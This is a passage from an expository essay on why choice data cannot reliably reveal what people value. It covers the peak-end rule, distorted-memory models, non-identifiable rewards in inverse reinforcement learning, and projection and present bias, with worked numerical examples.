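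The same problem would arise for a holiday planner trained on customers' star ratings, an example from *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022). The paper argues that ratings given afterwards are unlikely to be a plain sum of how each moment felt. It proposes a reward model with a hidden state that carries information forward, so that the reward for one moment can depend on earlier ones. Such a model can fit ratings better than a plain sum, but ratings given after the holiday measure M, so a better fit brings the planner closer to what customers will say when they get home.

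A learner can also derive comparisons that nobody made from assumptions about how value changes over time. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, studied 876 occasions when people interrupted and corrected a robot. One version of the learner assumes that the person's valuation of the robot's behaviour rose to a peak and then fell until the interruption, an idea Wang takes from the peak-end rule. It converts this assumed pattern into many ranked pairs of moments, although the person only decided when to step in. Scores learned from the moments before an interruption predicted corrections well, while scores learned from the corrections themselves better revealed the person's goal. Wang used these tests because the person's valuation cannot be observed. Both tests compare the scores with behaviour, so success is evidence about D.

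### The same trials on paper

People choose differently when they see the two cold-water trials described side by side. In unpublished experiments mentioned in the 1997 paper, people who chose between hypothetical pain profiles of the long and short trials almost always took the short one. The profiles make it obvious that the long trial contains the short one plus more pain.

Reading a description of pain isn't enough to make people account for its duration. In a 1992 study by Varey and Kahneman, people read series of discomfort ratings that someone had supposedly given every five minutes, and judged each series separately. They considered the series 2-5-8-4 much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although it is the same series with five more minutes of discomfort added. The peak and the end together explained 94% of the variation in their judgments, and duration explained only another 3%. These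 readers neglected duration even though they had no pain to remember. A direct comparison that makes the extra pain obvious seems to help. Most of the cold-water students could say which trial had lasted longer, but nothing prompted them to use that information.

One person can therefore have two different values of $\Delta D$ for the same pair of options. Suppose a dataset contains 100 choices from memory, 69 of which favour the long trial, and 100 choices between written profiles, 5 of which do. (The 5 is invented, since the paper gives no figure.) Fitted separately, the log-odds are about 0.8 and -2.9. Fitted together, they are about -0.5, which describes neither kind of choice. If enough of the data came from memory, the combined figure would change sign. A learner with a single score for each option would use the combined figure as its estimate of what people want, even though that figure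 depends on how many questions of each kind the researchers asked.

Designers can influence which D they measure. Bewley and Lecue showed people pairs of short videos side by side, with the videos looping indefinitely and no time limit, partly to weaken the peak-end effect. They present this as a partial remedy and acknowledge that summing independent judgments of each moment is mainly a mathematical convenience.

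*Preference-based serial decisions are counterintuitively influenced by emotion regulation and conscientiousness* compares planning with experience in the same people. Participants chose the order of a series of items in one task and rated sequences they had experienced in another. In both tasks, most people favoured sequences that improved towards the end and a minority favoured the reverse, but individuals did not consistently favour the same pattern in both. Someone who chose to have their favourite item first might still give the highest ratings to sequences that saved it for last. Noisy measurement could also explain the lack of correlation between the tasks, so this is weaker evidence than the reversal in the cold-water choices.

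For the cold-water trials, the choice on paper is clearly the better guide to E, because one option contains the other and nobody has to imagine how either would feel. But a written comparison of two different holidays is subject to all the errors of forecasting. Kahneman and colleagues raise the dilemma in a medical setting. Few patients would agree in advance to extra pain merely to improve a later memory, yet patients who had been through both versions of a procedure would generally choose the longer one. The researchers doubt that there is a straightforward answer to which preference should count.

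### Agents with distorted memories

Several researchers have modelled how choices develop when memory distorts the past. In *Choice mechanisms for past, temporally extended outcomes*, Vestergaard and Schultz (2015) used money, which made the true total easy to calculate. They first held an auction to measure how much each participant valued virtual coins of different sizes. Participants then watched two rapid sequences of coins and chose one to keep. In most pairs, one sequence contained every coin in the other, plus some more. In others, both contained the same coins in a different order.

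In the model that fitted best, memory works like a leaky bucket. Each coin adds its value $x_k$ at time $t_k$, and the contents drain away at a steady rate, so that at the end of the sequence, at time $T$,

$$M = \sum_k x_k\, e^{-(T - t_k)/\tau}.$$

M equals the true total when $\tau$ is very large, because nothing leaks, and depends mostly on recent coins when $\tau$ is small. For participants whose memories leaked, $\tau$ averaged about 12 seconds, so a coin seen six seconds earlier kept about 61% of its value. The model applies a logistic choice rule to these remembered values.

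In the main comparison, 32 men chose the sequence with fewer coins 13% of the time when it got worse towards the end and 29% of the time when it got better. A learner would infer log-odds of about 1.9 and 0.9 in favour of the larger sequence, as though the order of the coins changed the value of the extra ones. The eight participants who showed no leak chose the smaller sequence only 10% of the time, compared with 24% for the others. Other mechanisms are possible, because a simple bias towards rising sequences fitted eight participants better than a leak did.

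Artificial agents can develop a similar distortion. In *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias*, Veselý, Todorov and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to estimate the value of two ten-step paths. One gave a reward of 2 at every step, for a total of 20. The other gave 10 at the third step, 6 at the last and nothing at the rest, for a total of 16. Under some settings, the network valued the second path more highly. The large reward caused an outsized change in the network's weights, which also affected its estimates for other states. The error disappeared when the researchers used a training method that scales down unusually large changes. They offer this as an explanation of the peak-end rule in people, but it is so far only an analogy. The experiment used one very simple environment, and both paths were the same length, so it did not test duration neglect.

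In these studies the options stay the same no matter how often someone chooses them. Mitsokapas and Harris (2021), in *Decision-making with distorted memory*, model an agent whose choices shape its memories. At each step the agent picks one of two options and receives a random amount of utility. It remembers only the best result it has had from each option, and it chooses between them by the softmax rule. The more often it tries an option, the more chances that option has to produce a new record, so choosing an option can make the agent more likely to choose it again.

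Suppose the better option pays 1 on average and the worse one pays 0.5, and both occasionally pay much more (their payments follow exponential distributions). If the agent has tried the worse option 1,000 times and the better one only 10 times, its best result will typically be about 3.5 from the worse option and about 2.3 from the better one. With $b = 4$, the agent will pick the worse option about 99% of the time. A learner would infer from these choices a large preference for the option that pays half as much on average.

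Some randomness helps the agent leave the worse option. With almost none, it sticks to whichever option it tried first. Half of all agents start with the worse one, so the average payment is 0.75. As the noise $1/b$ increases, more agents leave the worse option, and the long-run average payment reaches its maximum of 1 when $1/b$ is about 0.5. With much more noise, agents still come to favour the better option, but very slowly.

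An agent can get stuck on one option even when both are equally good. *Random walkers with extreme value memory* (2015), which introduced an earlier version of the model, gave both options the same distribution of payments. If extreme payments are common enough, an agent ends up repeating one choice whatever the level of noise. Two agents with the same tastes and options can then settle on opposite choices because of a few lucky early results, and a learner that watched them afterwards would infer that they want different things.

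## Why can unlimited choice data fail to separate values from mistakes?

The cold-water students' choices misled the learner because the students relied on faulty memories. Often a learner can't detect mistakes however many choices it observes, and part of the difficulty of inferring values from choices remains even when the person makes no mistakes.

### Many rewards, one behaviour

A learner that has seen enough choices to know the exact probability of every action in every state can't recover a person's reward function. This is true even if the person's beliefs about the consequences of each action are accurate and the learner knows those beliefs, the discount factor $\beta$, and the softmax scale $b = 1$.

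Let $h$ be any function that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward function

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}[h(s') \mid s,a] - h(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Rawat and Rust trace this family of rewards to work by Andrew Ng and colleagues in 1999. Every member of the family produces the same behaviour, because the extra terms work like a loan. On the way to $s'$ the person receives an advance of $\beta h(s')$. On acting there she repays $h(s')$, which is worth exactly the advance once she discounts it by one step. The only term that never cancels is the repayment she owes at the start, $-h(s)$, and she owes it whatever she does. Decision utility becomes

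$$D'(s,a) = D(s,a) - h(s).$$

Every action in a given state loses the same amount, so the softmax probabilities don't change. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, add that any reward function that produces the same softmax behaviour must have this form. The ambiguity is therefore one free number per state.

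Suppose the walker can stay at home or spend a day climbing to a mountain hut, where she passes an evening before returning home. Let $\beta = 0.9$, and let $h$ be 0 at home and 2 at the hut. The formula turns the first row of this table into the second.

| | Day at home | Climb to the hut | Evening at the hut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening account | 0 | -1 | 2 |
| Climb account | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

On the evening account, she puts up with the climb for the sake of the hut. On the climb account, she enjoys the climb and is indifferent to the hut. The trip's value from home is $-1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 0.8$ on the evening account and $0.8 + 0$ on the climb account, so no record of her trips could distinguish the two, even though they differ completely on which moments of the trip feel good.

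A learner that only compares plans can often ignore this. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that all the rewards in the family give the same difference in value between any two policies, provided that the environment and the discount factor stay the same. But experienced utility (E) counts every moment equally, while the walker discounts later ones, so a learner that ranks plans by E has to change the discount factor. If the climb were worse, at -1.9, the trip's undiscounted total would be 0.1 under the evening account and -0.1 under the matching climb account. Both accounts would predict the same choices, but the trip would be worth taking only under the evening account.

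### Anchors and second environments

One remedy is an *anchor action* in each state, an action whose reward the learner already knows. If the learner knows that a day at home is worth 0 and an evening at the hut is worth 2, $h$ must be zero in both states, and only the evening account remains. The learner needs one known reward per state because $h$ has one free value per state.

The anchors must come from outside the choice data. Economists often give an outside option, such as leaving a website, a reward of zero. Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous", because a model with a wrong anchor can fit the data perfectly and still have the wrong rewards. If an engineer set the evening at the hut to zero for convenience, the learner would arrive at exactly the climb account. The choice of zero matters even more for a measure of E, because zero has to mean a neutral moment,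 and a record of someone leaving a website doesn't show whether leaving felt neutral.

A second environment can also narrow the possibilities. Suppose a landslide blocks the path, so that if the walker sets out, she makes the same climb but has to turn back and is home again the next morning. Staying and climbing now lead to the same place, so only their immediate rewards matter. She would set out on 27% of days under the evening account and 69% under the climb account. A few weeks of watching her would probably be enough to tell which account is right.

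Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact test for when two environments are enough. They build a matrix from the transition probabilities and discount factors of both. Behaviour in the two environments determines the reward, up to an added constant, exactly when the rank of this matrix (the number of linearly independent rows) is one less than twice the number of states. The walker has two states, so the rank must be 3, and it is 3 for the open and blocked paths. The test assumes that the reward is the same in both environments, which may not be true if losing a favourite path changes what a person values.

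Some parts of the reward stay hidden however many environments the learner sees. Rolland and colleagues show that this happens whenever a state includes something, such as the weather, that changes regardless of what the person does or what else happens. If every activity feels 3 units worse on a wet day, rain lowers the walker's E by the same amount whichever activity she picks, so it never affects her choice. The learner can find out that she prefers reading to climbing when it rains, but not how much she minds the rain itself, unless she has some choice that affects how much of it she gets, such as moving to a drier region.

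### When beliefs may be wrong

All of this assumed that the learner knew the person's beliefs. Without that assumption, the problem becomes much worse. Suppose there are three states and two actions. Choices give the learner only 3 free numbers, the probability of taking the first action in each state. More data makes the estimates of these numbers more precise but doesn't add new ones. The unknowns include 6 rewards, one for each combination of state and action. For each combination, the person also has beliefs about which of the three states will come next. Those three probabilities must add up to 1, so they contain two free numbers, which makes 12 across all the combinations. With the discount factor, there are 19 unknowns in total.

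Beliefs and rewards trade off against each other because choices depend on their product. Suppose the walker is deciding whether to climb a hill for the view, which she will see only if the sky clears. She might value the view at 10 and think it has a probability of 0.3. Or she might value it at 5 and think it has a probability of 0.6. Either way,

$$10 \times 0.3 = 5 \times 0.6 = 3.$$

If an afternoon with a book is worth 2, she climbs 73% of the time in both cases. Suppose the true probability is 0.3. If she values the view at 10, she is right about the weather, and climbing is worth 3 to her on average, more than the book. If she values it at 5, she is too optimistic about the weather. Climbing is then worth 1.5 on average, and she would be better off with the book. A helpful machine would encourage her to climb in the first case and warn her against it in the second, but it can't tell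 the two cases apart from her choices.

Economists usually resolve this ambiguity by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. A learner that made this assumption would attribute the optimist's error about the weather to her values, and infer that she values the view at 10, twice the real figure.

The same problem arises when the walker is certain to see the view and the only uncertainty is how much she will enjoy it. If she chooses by predicted utility (P), her choices can show that she expects 3 units of enjoyment, but not whether she will get 3 or 1.5.

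The competing explanations can even involve opposite desires. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls, which ends the hand and gives the money to the winner. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his manner that he will. For this hand, the reward functions in the two explanations are exact negatives of each other. Watching Alice play other hands would help in practice, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that interpreting those hands already requires many assumptions about how people think.

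Knowing either a person's values or their mistakes can make it possible to infer the other from their choices. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that treated the reward as known, 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of beliefs, the researchers could infer what servers believed about their chances when aiming in different directions. Few choices outside sport have such an obvious reward.

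Even when an observer knows an agent's reward, the agent's choices don't always determine its beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that chooses between two treatments and whose reward is known. The paper constructs two models of the disease that the system might have learned. For ordinary patients, both models give success rates of 40% for the first treatment and 60% for the second. For patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure, one model gives 20% and 80%, so the second treatment is still better, while the other gives 80% and 40%, so the first is better. An observer who has seen the system treat only ordinary patients therefore can't tell which model it has learned, or which treatment it would choose for patients on the drug. The system's behaviour does limit what it might believe,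 but in this example not enough to rule out either treatment.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann also drop the assumption, made so far, that the person maximises something given her beliefs. They model a person as two parts, a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$. The planner turns rewards into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's reasoning, false beliefs, forgetfulness and bias. Feeding the reward into the planner gives the policy, $p(R) = \pi$. To make the learner's task as easy as possible, they give it the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so further observation could add nothing.

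Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that every reward function $R$ is compatible with every policy $\pi$, because there is always a planner that ignores its input and outputs $\pi$. Some of the resulting explanations are absurd, and they single out three of these *degenerate* pairs of planner and reward function.

- The person wants nothing. Her reward is zero everywhere, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless.
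- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does. Her reward is 1 for the action she takes in each situation and 0 for any other, and her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person is perfectly irrational. Her reward is -1 for everything she does and 0 for everything else, and her planner always picks the worst action.

In the cold-water experiment, these pairs would mean that the students had no preferences about pain, that they valued choosing the long trial for its own sake, or that they hated choosing it and failed to avoid it. Each explanation fits their choices as well as the ordinary one, that they disliked pain and misremembered it.

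Scientists usually reject such explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy, so no pair that explains the behaviour can be much simpler than the policy. Adding a few lines to a program for the policy is enough to build any of the three degenerate pairs. These pairs are therefore among the simplest explanations, and a preference for simplicity favours them.

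Preferring simpler explanations also fails to distinguish a goal from its opposite. Reversing the sign of the reward, and reversing the planner to match, leaves behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program. The cold-water students seem to dislike pain and choose the trial they remember as less painful, but they can also be described as loving pain and choosing the trial they remember as less satisfying.

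These results assume a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent one in which the correct answer is the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider complexity measures that penalise slow programs, and find that these don't help. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but would probably admit other pairs that mix them.

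They also argue that the explanation most people would accept is much more complex than the degenerate ones. It has to specify, for example, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree, both between cultures and within them, about what counts as a mistake, so a full account of someone's biases contains information that isn't in her behaviour. The claim about complexity is a conjecture and the least secure part of the argument. The shortest description of a person's behaviour might well include her real goals and biases, much as a short physical law can underlie a long table of measurements. In that case the correct explanation would be about as simple as the degenerate ones, but simplicity still couldn't distinguish it from them or from its own reversed version.

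To show what this ignorance could cost, Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. The *regret* of a policy is the difference between the value it achieves and the best value available. For any policy $\pi$ that a machine might follow on the person's behalf,

$$\max_{R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R) \;\geq\; \tfrac{1}{2}\max_{\pi',R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\pi',R).$$

In other words, the machine's policy is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward function. Suppose a machine picks one of two toasters for the amnesic patient, and each toaster's reward lies between -1 and 1. The worst mistake is to pick a toaster worth -1 when the other is worth 1, for a regret of 2. A machine that tosses a coin has an expected regret of at most 1, and no other strategy can guarantee less. Without assumptions about the planner, even a complete record of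 the patient's behaviour can't improve that guarantee.

The bound describes the worst case and treats every reward function as possible. People do much better than this when they judge what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions* and hold that nobody could derive them from observed behaviour alone. If the learner's target is E, though, some of the missing information is factual rather than normative, such as whether the left-hand toaster hurts, even if the patient's choices will never reveal it.

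### Do practical learners escape?

An engineer could object that no working system considers a planner that always picks the worst action. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) systems fix the planner in advance, usually as softmax, and then search only for a reward. This excludes explanations in which the person has reversed goals or wants nothing. It also produces useful results, such as the route recommendations in Google Maps, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that current methods do well on many well-specified problems.

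Fixing the planner doesn't exclude the person who wants to do exactly what she does. Rawat and Rust give what they call a trivial estimator, which sets the reward of each action to the logarithm of its probability:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \ln \pi(a \mid s).$$

This reward fits any softmax behaviour perfectly. It belongs to the family at the start of this section, with $h(s)$ equal to the value the person expects from state $s$ onwards. It describes someone who finds an action more rewarding the more likely she is to take it. If the amnesic patient uses each toaster half the time, both get a reward of $\ln 0.5$, or about -0.69, which doesn't reflect the shock at all.

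An engineer who chooses a planner in advance is assuming information that the choices don't provide. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), methods that use only behaviour must make strong assumptions about how rewards lead to behaviour. The paper proposes collecting behaviour on some tasks where the rewards are already known.

How much a learner can recover also depends on which assumption it makes about a person's choices. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still finding out what is good for them. If the learner assumes only that a person's average regret shrinks towards zero over time, it can infer her favourite action in each state but nothing general about how she values the others. If it assumes softmax choice, it can estimate the whole reward function with a guaranteed limit on the error. But the paper acknowledges that a perfect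 softmax chooser would have to know the value of each action exactly. A learner that assumes softmax choice while trying to detect errors of forecasting or memory would therefore be assuming that there are none.

Nor does the problem depend on absurd planners. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) studies people who compare options without giving them their full attention. The log-odds of choosing option $i$ over option $j$ are

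$$\ell_{ij} = m_{ij}(v_i - v_j) + \eta_{ij},$$

where $v$ is the value the person would put on an option after careful thought, $m$ is how much attention she pays to the difference, and $\eta$ is a default, a pull towards one option whatever its value. For any values and any amounts of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the choices exactly.

The cold-water students chose the long trial with log-odds of 0.79. They could have valued it 0.79 units more than the short one, paid full attention and had no default. They could also have valued it 2 units less, given the difference half their attention and felt a default pull of 1.79 towards its milder ending, since $0.5 \times (-2) + 1.79 = 0.79$. Neither explanation is far-fetched. Ruling out defaults would at least keep the ranking right, because attention can't be negative, but the choices still wouldn't determine the sizes of the differences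 in value.

The paper concludes that a larger model, more comparisons of the same kind, or a prior over rewards isn't enough to recover the considered values. A prior would make the learner's answer look definite, but wherever several explanations fit equally well, the answer would just repeat the prior. The engineer's objection is therefore sound for a system that only has to predict which route a driver will take, but it gives no reason to treat the scores as a measure of how the drive felt.

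### A distorted user in another world

Most of these results concern someone whose behaviour is already settled. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that even when a person is still learning from experience, an observer of her choices cannot recognise one kind of distortion in how she views those experiences, although a distorted view might be expected to affect how she learns.

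In their model, a user chooses repeatedly between options, each with a fixed probability of turning out well. She doesn't know these probabilities and updates her beliefs about them after every outcome. She chooses by *Thompson sampling*: she randomly draws a success rate for each option from her current beliefs and takes the option with the highest draw. She reasons soundly from what she perceives, but she can misperceive outcomes. She perceives a good outcome as good with probability $u$ and a bad outcome as good with probability $v$. An unbiased user has $u = 1$ and $v = 0$.

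If an option truly turns out well with probability $\mu$, the biased user perceives a good outcome with probability

$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu).$$

Suppose option A turns out well 90% of the time and option B 50% of the time, with $u = 0.8$ and $v = 0.3$. Then

$$\nu_A = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.75, \qquad \nu_B = 0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.55.$$

The user acts only on the outcomes she perceives, which are good 75% of the time for A and 55% for B. An unbiased user would perceive the same distribution of outcomes in a world where those were the true rates. If the two users start with the same beliefs and follow the same rule, any given sequence of choices, however long, is as likely to come from one as from the other, so an observer who sees only choices can't do better than guess which user made them.

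Biechy and colleagues checked this with simulated users. They gave several classification methods 10,000 histories of each type, with up to 800 choices in each, and accuracy stayed within about 0.3 percentage points of 50%. An observer who began with even odds that the user was biased still had even odds at the end, while one who could also see the true outcomes moved steadily towards the right answer.

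The theorem holds only if the observer doesn't know the true success rates. An observer who knew the rates were 0.9 and 0.5 could notice that the user was behaving as if they were closer together. The observer might know the rates when the outcome is money, but they are much harder to learn when a "good outcome" means an evening that felt good and the distortion is in how the user remembers it. Biechy and colleagues write about perception rather than memory, but the mathematics is the same. In the memory case, the true rates describe experienced utility (E), which the observer can't see, and the distorted rates describe remembered utility (M).

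In this example the distortion does limited harm. The gap between the options shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2, so the user will probably take longer to settle on A, but A still looks better to her. This holds for any distortion that affects all options equally, because

$$\nu_A - \nu_B = (u - v)(\mu_A - \mu_B).$$

As long as she is more likely to perceive a good outcome as good than to perceive a bad one as good, a learner would still rank the options correctly and recommend A, though it would underestimate how much better A is.

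Biechy and colleagues use the same $u$ and $v$ for every option. Memory is unlikely to be so even-handed, since it favours episodes with vivid peaks and mild endings. Suppose A is a quiet evening at home, with the same distortion as before, and B is a party that tends to end well. The user remembers a good party as good with probability 0.9 and a bad one as good with probability 0.7. For B this gives

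$$\nu_B = 0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.80.$$

| How often each option is good | A: evening at home | B: party |
|---|---|---|
| As experienced | 90% | 50% |
| As remembered, same distortion for both | 75% | 55% |
| As remembered, kinder distortion for B | 75% | 80% |

The same proof applies because the user still acts only on what she remembers. She behaves exactly like an unbiased person for whom 75% of evenings at home and 80% of parties really are good, so she will eventually prefer parties. A learner that assumes her perception is accurate will infer that parties are better for her and send her more invitations. Out of every 100 parties, she will enjoy 50 and remember about 80 as enjoyable, whereas she would have enjoyed 90 out of 100 evenings at home.

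The theorem covers distortions that stay fixed, but confirmation bias changes with people's beliefs. The more they already like an option, the more heavily they discount its bad outcomes. Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can expose this kind of bias by deliberately making an option fail, but it is still unknown whether anyone could detect it just by watching.

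## When can choices alone reveal a forecasting or memory error?

The patient with two toasters is indifferent between them every morning, and a record of his breakfasts can't show why. Suppose someone asked him, a minute after a shock, which toaster he wanted to use tomorrow. He would presumably pick the right-hand one, then be indifferent again by morning. Both answers are about the same breakfast, so if he cares only about how breakfast feels, at least one of them rests on a mistake.

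An observer can expose some errors by finding choices that differ when they shouldn't. People may choose differently for the same future moment depending on how they feel now. They may abandon a plan without having learned anything new, or want something less after experiencing it. Occasionally they choose an option that is worse on any reasonable view. Each of these comparisons depends on an assumption about what should have stayed the same.

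### The same snack, hungry or full

Projection bias means predicting future tastes as if they will resemble present ones more than they really will. People usually get the direction of the change right. A hungry shopper knows that she will want less food after dinner, but she underestimates how much less. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, express this as a weighted average:

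$$\tilde u(c,s \mid s') = (1-\alpha)\,u(c,s) + \alpha\,u(c,s').$$

Here $c$ is what the person will consume, $s$ is the state she will be in when she consumes it, and $s'$ is her state now. The left-hand side is her predicted utility (P). If $\alpha = 0$, her forecast is accurate, and if $\alpha = 1$, she expects to feel about the snack exactly as she does now.

Suppose a snack is worth 10 to her when she is hungry and 4 when she is sated. While hungry, she values a snack for a sated moment at 7. Then $7 = (1-\alpha)\times 4 + \alpha \times 10$, which gives $\alpha = 0.5$. In general,

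$$\alpha = \frac{\tilde u(c,s \mid s') - u(c,s)}{u(c,s') - u(c,s)} = \frac{7-4}{10-4}.$$

The calculation needs three numbers, two from choices about eating now and one from a choice about eating later. The advance choice alone would show only that she values the snack at 7. Because $\alpha$ is a ratio of differences, it doesn't depend on the shift and scale that choices leave undetermined, but the hungry and sated values must share a scale. They would if, for instance, she would give up 10 units of savings for the snack when hungry and 4 units of the same savings when sated.

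Loewenstein and colleagues apply the idea to an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, who asked office workers to choose a snack to receive a week later. Some workers chose when hungry and others just after lunch. Some expected to be hungry when the snack arrived, and others did not. The table gives the percentage who chose an unhealthy snack, such as a chocolate bar, over fruit.

| | Will be hungry | Will be sated |
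|---|---|---|
| Hungry now | 78% | 42% |
| Sated now | 56% | 26% |

Workers in the same column were choosing for the same kind of moment, so present hunger should have made no difference, but it changed the figures by 22 and 16 percentage points. If the two cells in which present and future hunger match show people's true preferences, as Loewenstein and colleagues suggest, the softmax rule gives a rough value for $\alpha$. The log-odds are 1.27 when people are hungry both times and -1.05 when they are sated both times. Hungry people choosing for a sated moment have log-odds of -0.32, only part of the way from 1.27 to -1.05, which makes $\alpha$ about 0.31. For sated people choosing for a hungry moment, $\alpha$ is about 0.44. Both estimates treat each group as one average person, so the difference between them may mean little.

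### Buying a tent on a sunny day

Projection bias should also affect purchases of things that people use for years. Suppose a tent costs 110 and will last for 50 days of camping, and an average day with it is worth 2. The tent is a bad buy, since $50 \times 2 - 110 = -10$. But on a sunny Saturday, a day of camping seems worth 3. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the shopper values each future day at 2.5, so the tent appears to be worth $125 - 110 = 15$ more than it costs, and she buys it.

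On a wet Saturday she would make the opposite error and fail to buy the tent, but she could correct that by buying it later. Returning a tent is usually harder. Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that people who get several chances to buy will, on average, buy too many durable goods. A learner that observed only purchases would mistake these errors for a preference for tents.

In a study of more than 40 million car sales, *The Psychological Effect of Weather on Car Purchases* (2015) found that sales of convertibles and four-wheel-drive cars depended heavily on the weather at the time. According to *Weather matters when buying a home or car* (2012), convertible sales were 8.5% higher when the temperature was 20 degrees higher, after allowing for the season. In the two to three weeks after a snowstorm of about ten inches, the share of four-wheel-drive vehicles rose by 6%. None of the rational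 explanations the researchers considered fully accounted for the pattern. However, they could not conclude that projection bias was the cause, because a sunny day might also draw a buyer's attention to the open roof without changing her forecast of how much she will enjoy it.

Returned goods provide better evidence of a mistake, because the buyer has changed her mind. In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders*, Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang (2007) studied mail orders for cold-weather items. They estimated that customers were 3.95 percent more likely to return an item if the temperature was 30°F lower on the day they ordered it. If cold days only reminded people that they needed a coat, they would have no obvious reason to return more coats.

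Neither study's headline figure is an estimate of $\alpha$. In the tent example, the weather shifts the perceived value of each future day by $\alpha$ times the difference between today's value and the average. A strong bias could therefore produce the same sales as a weak one if the value of a day varied less. An observer who also knew what people would pay to hire a tent for a single day, in good and bad weather, could tell the two cases apart.

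### Plans that people abandon

Someone who agrees on Monday to do an hour's work on Friday, then refuses on Friday, may have misjudged how the work would feel. But she may also have forecast it correctly and given effort more weight once it was immediate. Economists call the second possibility *present bias*, and usually model it by multiplying everything that isn't immediate by a number $\beta$ below 1. Suppose she correctly forecasts that the work takes 9 units of effort, and she will later receive pay that she values at 10. On Monday both are in the future, so $\beta$ shrinks both and she agrees. On Friday only the pay is still in the future. With $\beta = 0.83$, it counts for 8.3 against an effort of 9, so she refuses.

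*An Experiment on Time Preference and Misprediction in Unpleasant Tasks* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) could separate these explanations because it varied more than the delay. Over seven weeks, 100 participants chose how many tedious transcription tasks to do at various wages, both immediately and on future dates. They also predicted what they would choose when the time came. They made some of the decisions just before a bout of work and others just after.

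| Comparison | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Work now, against work on a future date | 10–12% fewer tasks now | Present bias, with $\beta$ of 0.83 |
| Predicted choices, against actual ones | Participants foresaw at most 24% of their present bias | Error about one's own later choices |
| Choices just after working, against just before | 4–12% fewer tasks after | Projection bias |

Someone who foresaw 24% of the bias would expect to act as if $\beta$ were about 0.96, so participants were wrong about their own behaviour even on the most generous estimate. The comparison that Augenblick and Rabin attribute to projection bias most resembles the snack experiment, with tiredness in place of hunger. Perhaps working taught participants how dull the tasks were. That would be a good explanation in the first week, but it becomes less plausible as they have less left to learn.

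Tired people also make this error about others. *Failures in Forecasting* (Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch, 2023) describes an experiment in which workers said how willing they were to continue a tedious task, some while fairly fresh and others after doing more of it. Predictors who had also done the task then guessed the workers' answers, and projected their own current tastes onto the workers even when the difference was obvious. People who rate chatbot answers on behalf of imagined users could make the same error.

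Studies with fewer comparisons are harder to interpret. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks, and compared choices made two days ahead with choices made when the work was imminent. Present bias was far greater when the consequence of a choice was certain, so the size of a reversal can depend on a detail of the study's design. Part of what looks like impatience may also come from poor forecasting, since people in Gabaix and Laibson's model who forecast less accurately behave as if they were less patient.

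Even a clear reversal doesn't show which choice was right. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) gives the example of a pregnant woman who plans to give birth without anaesthetics, and would commit herself to that now if she could, but asks for them during labour. If the cause is projection bias, she could not appreciate beforehand how bad the pain would be, and her later choice is better. If the cause is a lack of self-control, her earlier plan is better, and she would want help keeping to it. A machine trying to help her should therefore do opposite things depending on which explanation is true. Further data might distinguish them. For example, if projection bias is the cause, her plan should change when someone asks her about it while she is in pain for another reason.

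Whether the plan or the later choice is better may also depend on the circumstances. Kaufmann (2021), in *Projection Bias in Effort Choices*, models people who stop work each day once they are tired. They do less each day than they had planned, whether their productivity is rising or falling over time. Doing less brings them closer to the best amount of effort when productivity is falling, but further from it when productivity is rising. A learner that always treated the plan as better, or always treated the later choice as better, would be wrong in one of these cases.

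### Newcomers and experienced choosers

People who have lived with an outcome should know more about it than people who are imagining it. If first-time buyers would pay more for a boat than owners would pay to replace one, the buyers may be expecting too much. But the two groups may also have different tastes, because owners who dislike boating tend to sell their boats, and years of boating may have changed what the remaining owners enjoy.

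Studying the same people before and after they receive an item removes the first difficulty. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants looked at a coffee mug, imagined owning it, and stated the lowest price at which they would sell it. After they received the mug, they stated their lowest price again. These prices were significantly higher than they had predicted, which suggests that they underestimated how attached to the mug they would become.

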